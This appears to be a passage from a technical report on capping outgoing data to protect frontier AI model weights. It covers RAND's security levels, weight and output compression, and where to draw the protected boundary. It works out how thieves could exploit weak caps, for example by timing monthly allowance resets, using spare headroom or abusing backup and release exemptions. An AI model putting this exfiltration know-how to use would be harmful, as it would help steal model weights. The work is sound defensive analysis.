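| Level | Attackers it should stop | Limit on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | None |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Researchers' own code: for example, 1% of the weights a year |
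| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | All connections together: for example, 5% of the weights a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Isolated network: 50 GB a month |

RAND calls these lists benchmarks, not a standard. It gives the 1% and 5% figures only as examples and says that setting the SL4 threshold more accurately will take more research. In 2024 it considered SL5 unachievable with existing technology.

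The leading companies still seem well short of the upper levels. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below SL3. A company can have some of the measures from a higher level without reaching it, as Anthropic does with its egress limits.

### SL3: 1% a year for researchers' code

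Researchers need to work with the weights in ways that customers don't, for example to find out why a model gave a wrong answer. At SL3, RAND recommends that nobody, including authorised staff, have direct read access to the weights, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. It suggests three alternatives. Researchers can use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer. They can work freely in a guarded room whose computers have no outside connection. Or they can run any code on a secure server, provided the server's total output stays below a limit, for example 1% of the size of the weights per year.

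The output limit is useful because checking code is hard. RAND points out that a function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but a program can call it repeatedly until it has them all. Limiting the total number of outgoing bytes stops this without anyone having to understand the code.

The 1% limit applies only to researchers' own code. Public services come under the checked functions, and SL3 limits how fast each account can query the model but doesn't cap the services' total output. RAND estimates that even at 100 tokens a second, stealing all the weights would probably take months. That estimate is much too short for a single account. At about four bytes per token, the account receives 400 bytes a second, so copying 1 TB would take 79 years. A thief would need about a hundred accounts to do it in months.

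RAND illustrates the 1% rule with a server that has one connection for incoming code and data and another for results, which is limited to 400 KB an hour. According to the report, this lets researchers read at most about 100 bits per second, but 400 KB an hour is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second, so RAND probably meant "bytes". At that limit, the server could send out 3.5 GB a year. RAND notes that some frontier models are already 1 TB or larger. For a 1 TB model, 3.5 GB is 0.35% of the weights, well within the rule.

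RAND's other example breaks the rule. It gives each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB of output a month, with a hard limit of, say, 50 accounts. (The quota presumably replaces the hourly limit, since 400 KB an hour adds up to less than 300 MB a month.) Together, the accounts could send out 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model. Elsewhere in the SL3 measures, RAND allows up to 100 people this kind of access. If each had the same quota, they could take out 1.2 TB a year, more than the whole model.

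The quota protects against a single dishonest researcher, who would need almost 42 years to take a 4-bit copy of the example model. It protects much less against an outsider who has taken over the server and can use everyone's quota. To keep within 1% a year, the operator in the example could give each of 50 accounts only about 33 MB a month. A shared pool of 20 GB a year would be more practical, since few researchers will need their full share every month.

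### SL4: 5% a year for all connections

SL4's limit is a higher percentage than SL3's, but it covers much more. RAND wants all continuous connections between the protected zone and the outside world to share one allowance, for example 5% of the size of the weights per year. This includes the public service, which SL3 leaves uncapped. RAND also wants hardware to enforce the limit, because it no longer trusts software at critical points when the attacker is a state. At SL4 it asks for four independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, and a hardware limit is a good candidate for one of them.

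For the example model, a limit of 5% a year is 100 GB, or a steady 25 kbit/s, less than half the speed of a dial-up modem. RAND suggests using cables with limited bandwidth, but even a 10 Mbit/s link can carry about 39 TB a year, nearly 400 times the limit. A slow cable would therefore also need a byte counter to enforce the limit.

RAND also doesn't specify whether the 5% limit applies to each protected zone or to all of them together. It allows any number of zones, each with its own copy of the weights, and a zone can be a single device or a whole data centre. If every zone has its own allowance, a thief inside five of them can take a different part of the model from each, up to the 5% limit, and have a quarter of the data within a year. That is enough for a complete 4-bit copy, which would take five years to get out of one zone. The operator should therefore set one allowance for the model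 and divide it among the zones.

### SL5: 50 GB a month from an isolated network

RAND offers two ways to store the weights at SL5. One is a network with no connection to the outside world. Data can leave it only rarely, on encrypted storage devices, after a strict review and with the approval of several people. RAND caps the total at 50 GB a month across all forms of communication, including paper. Each device's capacity must be at most a hundredth of the size of the full weights. That is 20 GB for the example model, so a 25 GB Blu-ray disc would be too large.

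The other way is to keep the weights inside tamper-proof hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. Banks and certificate authorities already protect cryptographic keys this way, in hardware security modules. RAND expects public services at SL5 to run on a version built for AI models, but in 2024 it knew of no such device. RAND exempts the transfer of the weights into these devices from the 50 GB cap. Without that exemption, the developer would need 40 months to move its own 2 TB model out of the isolated training network.

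SL5's limit of 50 GB a month adds up to 600 GB a year, which is 30% of the example model's weights and more than the 5% that SL4 allows for any model smaller than 12 TB. But SL4's limit applies to continuous connections, through which data leaves without anyone looking at it, whereas people have to approve every transfer that counts towards SL5's limit. Most of the protection at SL5 therefore comes from the reviewers. If a thief can hide pieces of the weights in files that look like research results, 50 GB a month is a high limit. An operator who doubts that reviewers would notice could apply the 5% rule to these transfers too, which would limit them to about 8 GB a month for the example model.

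### RAND's figures applied to the example model

The table shows how long a thief who could use the entire allowance would need to transfer a copy of the weights out, for each of the three copy sizes that the compression evidence suggests planning for.

| Limit | Data allowed per year | 500 GB copy | 250 GB copy | 62.5 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 143 years | 71 years | 18 years |
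| SL3: 1% a year | 20 GB | 25 years | 12.5 years | 3.1 years |
| SL3: 50 accounts, 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 10 months | 5 months | 38 days |
| SL4: 5% a year | 100 GB | 5 years | 2.5 years | 7.5 months |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 10 months | 5 months | 38 days |

The two monthly allowances are the weak ones. At 600 GB a year, a thief could finish the 250 GB copy within the roughly seven months that a stolen model may stay ahead of free ones. Because the allowance resets monthly, a thief can also get the 62.5 GB copy out in two days by using one month's allowance on its last day and the next month's the day after.

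The fixed limits become safer as models grow, because the same number of gigabytes is a smaller share of a larger model. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights are 5.56 TB, so 600 GB a year is 11% of them.

### The tenfold allowance for compression

RAND warns defenders against basing egress limits on the full file size. Since 4-bit copies work well, it recommends assuming 4 bits per weight when setting a limit, even if the servers hold the weights at higher precision. It adds that a thief might not need all of a mixture-of-experts model, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. To allow for further reductions, RAND suggests treating the effective size as at least ten times smaller than the model's actual size in memory, and preferably smaller still.

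RAND's reasons support a larger factor than ten. Going from 16 to 4 bits divides the size by four, and taking only a quarter of the weights divides it by four again, for a combined factor of 16. The example model would shrink to 125 GB, compared with 200 GB under the tenfold rule.

However, published results don't yet show that a model remains useful with three-quarters of its weights removed. The makers of cut-down open models have removed between a quarter and a half, and the larger cuts required retraining or careful selection. RAND may still be right about a thief who wants a single skill, such as hacking, and keeps only the experts that matter for it.

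Compression of the whole model is now close to the tenfold allowance, which for 16-bit weights means 1.6 bits per parameter. Allowing for that much compression seemed very cautious in 2024, but Unsloth now offers a version of Kimi K3 at 1.7 bits, 9.4 times smaller than the 16-bit weights, that it considers usable without retraining. With retraining, Brown and colleagues compressed a small model by a factor of 14 with little loss of quality, although their larger model, which they retrained only briefly, performed badly when compressed by a factor of 10.5. Ten is therefore still a fair estimate of how far a capable thief could compress a 16-bit frontier model today, but it no longer leaves much margin.

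The effect of RAND's rule depends heavily on which file the defender divides by ten. RAND refers to the size in memory, and many developers now serve their models at about 4 bits per parameter. A tenth of Kimi K3's released 1.56 TB is 156 GB, or 0.45 bits per parameter. Nobody has shown a usable copy of a frontier model that small. Even the most extreme version of K3 available, whose quality claims remain unexplained, is more than twice as large. The rule is therefore barely sufficient for a model served at 16 bits and very cautious for one served at 4. Defenders can avoid the ambiguity by setting the limit in bits per parameter. Half a bit per parameter, which gives 62.5 GB for the example model, is safer than a tenth of the 16-bit file.

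It is also not entirely clear whether RAND's 1% and 5% refer to the actual size of the weights or to the discounted size. Its advice to set limits "accordingly" suggests the discounted size. For the example model, that would reduce the SL3 budget from 20 GB to 2 GB a year and the SL4 budget from 100 GB to 10 GB, and all the corresponding times in the table would be ten times longer. But RAND's figure of 400 KB an hour, about 3.5 GB a year, fits only if the percentages refer to the actual size. For a 1 TB model, 3.5 GB is 3.5% of the discounted size of 100 GB.

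A defender can choose between the two readings by starting from how long a theft needs to take. Under the looser reading, even the 62.5 GB copy would take more than three years to steal at 1% a year, which is probably long enough. At 5% a year it would take seven and a half months, so an SL4 operator worried about extreme compression has good reason to use the stricter reading.

### What RAND has published since

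RAND revised the report in June 2024 without changing the limits. The revision only added acknowledgements, corrected the formatting and extended an appendix on methods of attack.

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues apply the same approach to know-how such as training techniques. They describe their work as an extension of the 2024 framework and rename its levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level". They also note that know-how has no natural "size defense". Someone can leak an important idea in a phone call, so an egress limit does not protect it.

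Two weeks later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed purpose-built facilities for running models under threat from advanced state hackers. The design relies on strict partitioning and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND recommends these facilities for national security and emergency response, and believes developers could build them today with proven technology. Outside RAND, Thiergart and colleagues have turned SL5 into a more detailed draft standard.

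### Small models with dangerous capabilities

RAND warns that limiting output may stop being workable if much smaller models acquire capabilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. For example, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at 16 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits. A single researcher with a quota of 1 GB a month could take out the 4-bit copy in 15 months, and SL5's monthly allowance would be enough for three 4-bit copies.

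Limits set as a percentage of checkpoint size would still give long exfiltration times in theory, but they would allow too little traffic for most purposes. For a 60 GB checkpoint, a limit of 5 per cent a year allows 3 GB, or 95 bytes a second. That is about 16 words a second, which is slower than a chatbot usually writes to a single customer.

### The dispute among RAND's experts

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about limiting the output of systems that have access to the weights. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would barely hinder legitimate use. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND doesn't say how many experts took each view, but it kept the limits in its recommendations. By contrast, the experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although it was not ready for production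 at the time. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed area that administrators cannot read.

Some of the disagreement about effectiveness probably came from different views of the attacker. RAND's experts were deeply divided about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. People who hold the second view will expect little from any defence, including an egress limit. But a limit on volume has an advantage over most other defences, because an attacker who exploits an unknown software flaw still has to get the same number of bytes through the same cable.

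Most later work supports these limits. Brown and colleagues, whose results are the strongest evidence that weights can be made small, still call strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report based on input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, describes weights as "uniquely defensible" because their size makes them hard to smuggle out. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, again lists throughput limits among the measures the United States should develop. These are expert judgements rather than results of tests against a real intruder.

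How much the limit hinders work depends on what the system is for and, in research, mainly on where the analysis takes place. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each producing 7,000 16-bit numbers per token. Saving all of them takes 840 KB per token, so a researcher allowed to take out 33 MB a month would reach the limit after about 40 tokens. If the researcher analyses the numbers on the secure server and takes out only the written conclusions, 33 MB is enough for more than five million words. Researchers could therefore work within the limit, but only after someone had rebuilt their tools. RAND acknowledges that much popular software for debugging and for studying the inner workings of models requires full access to the weights, which SL3 would forbid.

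The sceptics have the better case for a public service, at least against the 5% rule. RAND assumes that frontier models must be available online, but under SL4 the example's customers would have to share 100 GB a year, as much as they now receive in a day.

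## How low a limit a public AI service can accept

A public service has to set its cap above the traffic its customers generate, and for a popular model that traffic is large compared with the weights. Rinberg estimated in 2026 that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB. A cap just high enough for this traffic would delay a thief by about a day. RAND's 5% rule would allow the example model only 274 MB a day, about 3,650 times less than OpenAI's estimated traffic. An operator can narrow this gap by compressing answers before they leave the protected zone. Tested methods make ordinary chat text roughly 10 to 20 times smaller without changing a word.

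### Counting the tokens that leave

For a text service, the daily traffic is

D = output tokens sent per day × bytes per token,

plus whatever the network protocol adds. The operator can read D off a counter on the outgoing cable. Outsiders have to start from the token volumes that companies announce, and some announce none. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing doesn't report any, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain.

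Google has published the most recent figure. In October 2026 its model APIs, through which other companies' software uses its models, were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The figure had been 7 billion a year earlier and, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), about 22 billion one quarter earlier. At that pace traffic doubles every five and a half months, so a cap that suits current customers will soon be too tight unless the models grow in size as fast.

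These volumes include both input and output tokens, but input travels into the data centre and doesn't count towards an egress limit. Rinberg assumed that half of all tokens were output but thought the true share was probably lower. Rinberg also added up the usage of about 20 AI safety researchers, much of it by coding agents, and found that output was only about 5% of the data. The table assumes that 10% of tokens are output and that each token takes up 4 bytes as plain text.

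| Service | Tokens processed per day | Output tokens | Plain text per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, November 2025 | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 0.4 TB |
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 860 billion | 3.5 TB |
| Google's APIs, October 2025 | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 4 TB |
| Google's APIs, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 18 TB |

The OpenRouter figure comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to models from many developers. The OpenAI figure comes from an announcement of 6 billion tokens a minute, reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. API volumes leave out the companies' own apps, which can handle more tokens than the APIs. When Google's APIs were handling about 10 trillion tokens a day, PYMNTS put its total at 1.3 quadrillion a month, or about 43 trillion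 a day.

*Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's remark in December 2025 that an AI company might be generating around 10 trillion tokens a day. That would be 40 TB of text a day if all of it were output sent to users. His figure is so close to the API volume of 8.6 trillion tokens that he may have been counting prompts too.

Rinberg's estimate of 1 TB a day for OpenAI contains a mistake. OpenRouter's trillion tokens a day, at 2 bytes each, come to 2 TB, but the calculation uses 500 GB. Correcting this gives 4 TB a day for OpenAI, close to the 3.5 TB in the table. The rest of this section still uses 1 TB, which is a sensible figure for a single model because a large company spreads its traffic over several.

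An operator can also roughly halve its traffic by sending tokens across the boundary as numbers and turning them into text outside. A token averages about four letters, or 4 bytes of plain text, but 17 bits, or about 2 bytes, are enough to identify each token in a vocabulary of 100,000.

A company that runs a model in ten data centres can give each a tenth of the total cap, so a thief who has broken into only one needs ten times as long. But the data centres probably run the same software, so the same flaw may let a thief into all ten. The cautious choice for D is therefore the model's total traffic from all sites. Some of those sites may belong to other companies. Strauss and O'Reilly note that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and much of the traffic from those sales presumably leaves from those companies' data centres.

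### Images and sound

If the average answer is 500 tokens (2 KB of plain text) and one in 750 includes a 1.5 MB image, images double the traffic. A minute of speech at 24 kbit/s takes up 180 KB, about 200 times as much as the same words in text. These image and audio formats are already compressed, so compressing them again would save little.

It's better to generate images and speech outside the protected zone. The protected model can write a description of the picture, and an image model whose theft would matter less to the developer can draw it. A small speech model can read the answer aloud, though a protected model that can produce speech directly would then lose control over tone of voice. Video is larger still, and a video model that needs protecting should have its own zone and its own limit.

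### Hidden reasoning and agents

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, and the user sees only the answer, about 91% of the output doesn't have to leave. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* recommends keeping such reasoning inside, along with the rejected drafts when a system writes several answers and picks the best. Token counts normally include reasoning, so the table probably overstates the traffic that has to leave.

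Agents, by contrast, increase the output each user receives, because they work through long tasks by issuing commands, reading the results and issuing more. The researchers in Rinberg's estimate received about 5 GB of output a week in total, or 36 MB per person per day. That is about 1,200 times the ten pages a day that Brown and colleagues assumed for a chatbot user. These researchers are heavy users, but a service whose customers move from chat to agents should still expect D to rise steeply, even if the number of customers stays the same.

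Much of this traffic exists because the agent's tools run on the customer's computer, so every command has to cross the boundary. If the files and test programs are kept next to the model, only the finished work has to leave. Greenblatt proposes an intermediate data centre of this kind for the developer's own researchers, with its own limit on outgoing data, and suggests subsidising heavy outside users to work there too. But the operator then has to run customers' code close to the weights, which gives an attacker more ways to try to steal them.

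### Greenblatt's lifetime budget

Greenblatt argued in 2024 that a developer's best model might write so little over its whole life that a lifetime output budget could be smaller than the weights. A company that expects to spend far more on running a model than on training it would gain more by training a better one. Greenblatt therefore expected a top model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in service as in training, and possibly fewer than in training. The Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding about how to divide computing power between model size and data, calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22. Most tokens in service are prompts, so the number of tokens written might be in the same range as the number of parameters.

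For the example model, the rule gives 20 trillion training tokens. If the model processes the same number in service and a tenth of them are output, it writes 2 trillion tokens, or 8 TB of plain text. That is four times the size of the 16-bit weights, so the plan depends on compression. Greenblatt hoped to compress each token to 0.1 bits, which would shrink the lifetime output to 25 GB, less than half the size of even the 62.5 GB copy. If the model processed a hundred times as many tokens, however, the compressed output would be 2.5 TB, and the budget would no longer prevent a theft.

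Greenblatt also made an estimate for GPT-6, then hypothetical, starting from 1 TB for GPT-4 and assuming that each generation would have ten times as many parameters, which put GPT-6 at 100 TB. If the model wrote a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, the books would total 800 trillion tokens, or 10 TB at 0.1 bits per token, a tenth of the size of the weights. A second estimate, extrapolated from OpenAI's traffic in early 2024, was 200 trillion tokens over six months.

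Later data support the traffic estimate. OpenAI's API alone would generate about 160 trillion tokens in six months at its October 2025 rate, if a tenth of the tokens were output. But the model sizes that developers have disclosed are far below 100 TB. Kimi K3 takes up 5.56 TB at 16 bits, and Elon Musk has said that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion parameters, or 12 TB at the same precision. The 10 TB of compressed books would be about as large as Grok 5's 16-bit weights and several times as large as a 4-bit copy.

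Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that the scheme could cheaply force thieves to break the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defence without guaranteeing this. Greenblatt later became more doubtful because OpenAI had begun to release smaller models, such as o1-mini, which Greenblatt guessed had around 100 billion parameters. Developers also have a reason to keep models small if they reason at length, since smaller models cost less per token. Greenblatt thought hidden reasoning partly offset this, because users receive only a small share of what such models write.

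The largest models have grown again since then, but the 25% now looks too high for a popular service. A model that sends 1 TB of plain text a day for four months, roughly Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5's lifetime, sends 30 trillion tokens. Even if each token took only 0.1 bits, the total would be 375 GB. A lifetime budget that large would stop a thief from taking a 4-bit copy of the example model but not a 2-bit one. Whether a limit could at least delay the theft usefully depends on how far real answers can be compressed.

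### Compressing answers with a weaker model

In Greenblatt's scheme, a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate runs in both the inner and outer data centres. The outer data centre receives a customer's question, gives it a number and passes it to the inner one. The strong model, whose weights never leave the inner data centre, writes the answer. The inner data centre uses the weak model to compress the answer and sends out the result with the question's number. The outer data centre, which still has the question, uses its own copy of the weak model to restore the answer.

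The compression works because the weak model can predict most of the answer. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to encode the answer as a short binary number. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each token in the answer, multiplies the interval's width by that token's probability.

| Next token | Weak model's probability | Interval after this token |
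|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| . | 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 |
| end of answer | 0.9 | 0 to 0.36 |

Any number in the last interval identifies the whole answer. The two bits 00 are enough, because every binary fraction that starts with them is below 0.25, compared with 48 bits for "Paris." as plain text. To decode the two bits, the outer data centre runs its weak model to get the same probabilities, finds that the number falls in the share belonging to "Paris", adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

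A token with probability p costs about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits. One that the weak model considers 90% likely costs 0.15 bits, and one that it gives a chance of 1 in 1,000 costs 10. Averaged over many answers,

bits per token = randomness of the strong model's choices + mismatch between the two models.

In information theory, the randomness is the entropy and the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The randomness arises because services usually pick each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. If both models give "big" and "large" a probability of one half each, sending the choice still takes one bit. Greenblatt suggests that the outer data centre send in the random seed, so that both sides draw the same random numbers. The weak model would then often make the same choice as the strong one, and in principle only the mismatch would have to be sent. Developers could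 also reduce the mismatch by training the two models to agree wherever this lowers quality only slightly.

Greenblatt was not certain how to build this version. In a small experiment for the same post, Fabien Roger removed the randomness by having Pythia models always pick the most likely token. A weaker Pythia model then compressed the answers to under 1 bit per token. Compression improved with model size, but reaching 0.1 bits per token seemed to require further measures.

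### Measured compression

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tested compression on LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The compressor was Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On its own, it reached a compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size) of 0.18. The researchers then sorted the conversations by topic and trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, for ten of the topics. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09. A real service has to choose the adapter before the outer side has seen the answer, so the paper also tested a program that chose from the question alone. It picked the right topic only 55% of the time but still reached 0.10, because even a wrong adapter helped. On a second set of conversations, the ratio fell similarly, from 0.17 to 0.10.

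The paper measures its compression ratios against the size of the token numbers, not the plain text. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000, so each token number takes 15 bits, compared with about 32 bits per token for plain text. A ratio of 0.18 therefore means about 2.7 bits per token, or an output compression factor of 12 relative to plain text, and a ratio of 0.09 means about 1.35 bits, or a factor of 24. Assuming a factor of 10 for an ordinary weak model and 20 for one with adapters leaves a small margin. However, the conversations date from 2023 or earlier, and answers from today's much stronger models may be harder for a 7-billion-parameter model to predict.

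More compression is possible if the user doesn't need the model's exact words. In the same paper, Claude Opus solved competition maths problems and then rewrote its solutions as briefly as possible. The compression ratio fell from 0.073 to 0.039, and to 0.034 using the most compressible of ten rewrites. The rewrites were about four times shorter but only roughly halved the data to send, because the predictable phrases they removed already took almost no data to send. Choosing the most compressible version hardly affected accuracy. The tests did not measure whether the short versions were as clear or as useful for learning, which many customers would care about.

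The most extreme method sends out ten bits per answer instead of text. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, drafts an answer outside the boundary and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus, inside the boundary, answers each question with one bit, and Haiku uses the bits to revise the draft. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because a copy of Haiku inside can generate the same ones. The ten bits are 0.0006 to 0.004 times the size of a full answer. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, the revised drafts were right 23% to 72% of the time on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

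Most of that gain came from Haiku checking its own work. It did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, which needs no bits.

| Test | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 10.8% | 6.9% |
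| Basic programming (MBPP) | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Very hard questions (HLE) | 6.5% | 7.9% |

On average, Opus's replies added about two percentage points. The highest score, 72%, comes from only twelve problems. Opus could also see the correct solution while replying, which a real service could not. Asking a hundred questions instead of ten gave only small and inconsistent gains. Customers who pay for the strong model would notice the difference, so a defender shouldn't rely on this method yet.

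Even the lossless method has practical problems. Both copies of the weak model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* warns that different hardware or a different grouping of requests can change them slightly. One mismatch can garble the rest of an answer. The paper suggests restarting the code at regular intervals, which confines the damage to one block, but describes the problem as unsolved. An operator will need to resend some answers as plain text, which uses much more of the allowance. If 1% of answers go out uncompressed, a compression factor of 20 falls to 17.

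Packet headers can also wipe out the saving. Under the usual internet protocols, headers take at least 40 bytes per packet, while ten compressed tokens take about 2. Greenblatt therefore suggests bundling tokens from many answers into one message, for example ten tokens from each of 128 answers. At 1.5 bits per token, that message would carry 240 bytes of text, and the headers would add only 17%.

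Compression adds a manageable amount of computing. Running a 7-billion-parameter model once to compress the text and once to decompress it adds roughly 13% to the work per token of a model like Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters for each token. Hidden reasoning needs no compression, so it adds none of this extra work.

### Combining the two compressions

With an output compression factor of o, the cap can be as low as D ÷ o bytes a day. The thief still needs W ÷ c bytes (the 16-bit weights divided by the weight compression factor), so a thief who uses the whole cap takes

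t = (W × o) ÷ (D × c) days.

The example model is 2 TB and produces 1 TB of text a day. With an output factor of 10 and a weight factor of 4, the result is (2 × 10) ÷ (1 × 4) = 5 days. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Exfiltration time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 days |
| No output compression | 12 hours |
| Output factor of 20 (weak model with adapters) | 10 days |
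| Output factor of 60 (concise rewriting of maths answers) | 30 days |
| Output factor of 320 (0.1 bits per token) | 160 days |
| Weight factor of 8 | 2.5 days |
| Weight factor of 32 | 15 hours |
| Weights of 5.56 TB (Kimi K3) | 14 days |
| Weights of 200 GB (100 billion parameters) | 12 hours |
| 100 GB of text a day | 50 days |
| 18 TB of text a day | under 7 hours |

Traffic varies more than any other input, so it usually determines whether an egress cap can work. A company's strongest model may get far less traffic than its popular cheap ones, especially if the service sends easy questions to a smaller model.

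The formula also gives the compression an operator needs. For the theft to take ten days at 1 TB a day, the output factor has to be T × D × c ÷ W = 10 × 1 × 4 ÷ 2 = 20, which adapters can just about achieve. Meeting RAND's 5% rule at 1 TB a day would require a factor of 3,650. Even replacing an average AIME solution of 1,083 tokens with ten yes-or-no answers would fall slightly short, with a factor of about 3,500.

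### Headroom for peaks

The five-day estimate is for a cap equal to the average traffic, but with that cap the service would turn customers away on every busy day. Raising the cap to h times the average divides the exfiltration time by h.

With a daily budget, h depends on the busiest day. Suppose weekday traffic is 20% above the weekly average. Google's API traffic rose by about 40% in three months, so a budget that the operator reviews every quarter must also start about 40% higher to leave room for growth. These two allowances make h about 1.7 and cut the five days to three. With monthly reviews, the allowance for growth is only about 12%, and h falls to 1.35.

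The size of compressed traffic also depends on the kind of text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, role-play had a compression ratio of 0.05 and general chat 0.11, so traffic could double if customers switched from role-play to general chat, even with the same number of tokens. An operator should therefore measure peaks after compression.

Headroom most helps a cautious thief, who takes only the spare part of the cap, (h − 1) × D ÷ o.

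| Cap compared with average traffic | Thief uses the whole cap | Thief uses only the spare part |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 4.5 days | 50 days |
| 1.7 times | 3 days | 7 days |
| 3 times | 40 hours | 2.5 days |

Cutting the headroom from 3 to 1.1 slows an open theft by a factor of less than three, but a hidden one by a factor of twenty. To work with so little headroom, the operator can postpone jobs that aren't urgent to the weekend and, on unusually busy days, answer some customers with a weaker model outside the zone instead of raising the cap.

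Compression makes the limit workable for the operator in the running example, whose service sends 100 GB of text a day and who needs ten days to stop a theft. If the operator compresses the output by a factor of 20 and allows headroom of 1.35, it can set the cap at 6.75 GB a day. That is well below the highest caps that would protect against theft of a 4-bit copy (50 GB a day) or a 2-bit copy (25 GB), but just above the 6.25 GB for a copy compressed by a factor of 32. A provider with ten times the traffic would need a cap of 67.5 GB a day, and would have to detect and stop the theft of a 4-bit copy within about a week.

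## Where to place the limit and how to enforce it

The operator in the running example chose a cap of 6.75 GB a day. The cap protects the model only if every readable copy of the weights is behind it and it keeps working after an attacker takes over the servers. The operator therefore has to decide which machines belong inside the protected zone, then select equipment to measure how much data leaves it.

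### Drawing the boundary

The machines that train, store and run a model exchange far more data than any useful cap allows. If the operator saves the 14 TB checkpoint every three hours, as often as BigScience saved BLOOM's, the training cluster sends 112 TB a day to storage. That is over 2,000 times the 50 GB daily cap that would protect a 4-bit copy. The storage therefore has to be inside the boundary, because otherwise the operator would have to exempt this connection from the cap, and a thief could use the exemption.

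The same applies to machines that run the model during reinforcement learning, which need updated weights from the training machines every few minutes or hours, and to research machines that read the weights directly. Copies in crash files are easier to overlook. A server that crashes may write its memory, including the weights, to a file, which an engineer may then send to the manufacturer for diagnosis.

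The operator can store an encrypted backup anywhere, but a backup stored outside the zone has to cross the boundary first. A connection that can carry a 2 TB encrypted backup can also carry 2 TB of weights that a thief has encrypted with a different key, and nobody monitoring the connection could tell the two apart. The operator should either keep backups inside the zone or handle each one as an approved full copy, as described below.

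Customer accounts, billing and staff laptops can stay outside the egress-limited zone. A smaller zone has less software for an attacker to exploit, but moving out a system that needs a lot of data from the zone uses up the egress allowance. Thiergart and colleagues accept a larger zone and restrict what runs in it. Their enclaves run only tested and signed code, and staff may not program interactively there. Models write and run their own research experiments in confined environments outside the enclave.

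The cap applies only to outgoing data, so it doesn't directly limit how much training data can come in. But under the usual internet protocol, the receiver sends back confirmations, which count toward the cap. Importing 60 TB of text takes about 41 billion packets, and one 40-byte confirmation for every two packets adds up to 820 GB of outgoing traffic, more than a 4-bit copy of the model. Bringing the text in on drives or through a data diode avoids this traffic.

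### Large transfers between sites

An operator that serves the 4-bit copy from ten data centres has to send out 5 TB for each new version. Under a cap of 6.75 GB a day, a single 500 GB copy would take 74 days. If the operator lifted the cap on release day, a thief already inside the zone could wait for the next release and send out a copy in seven minutes at 10 Gbit/s. Replicating checkpoints to a second site as a backup creates the same problem.

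Training across several data centres is harder still, because the sites exchange data throughout training. Normally, each site calculates gradients on its own share of the data, and the sites average them before every update. For the example model, the gradients take up 2 TB at 16 bits. If a step lasts a minute, each site has to send about 267 Gbit/s. Some methods let the sites train separately and exchange results only every few hundred steps. With 500 one-minute steps between exchanges, each site would send 5.8 TB a day. Rounding the results to 4 bits would reduce this to 1.4 TB, which is still nearly 30 times the 50 GB cap.

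The operator could instead treat both sites as one zone and join them with an encrypted link that doesn't count towards the cap. Somebody who taps the cable couldn't read the traffic. However, a thief who breaks into the less secure site may then reach the weights at both sites, and the encryption equipment becomes part of the boundary. All other connections from the two sites would have to share one cap.

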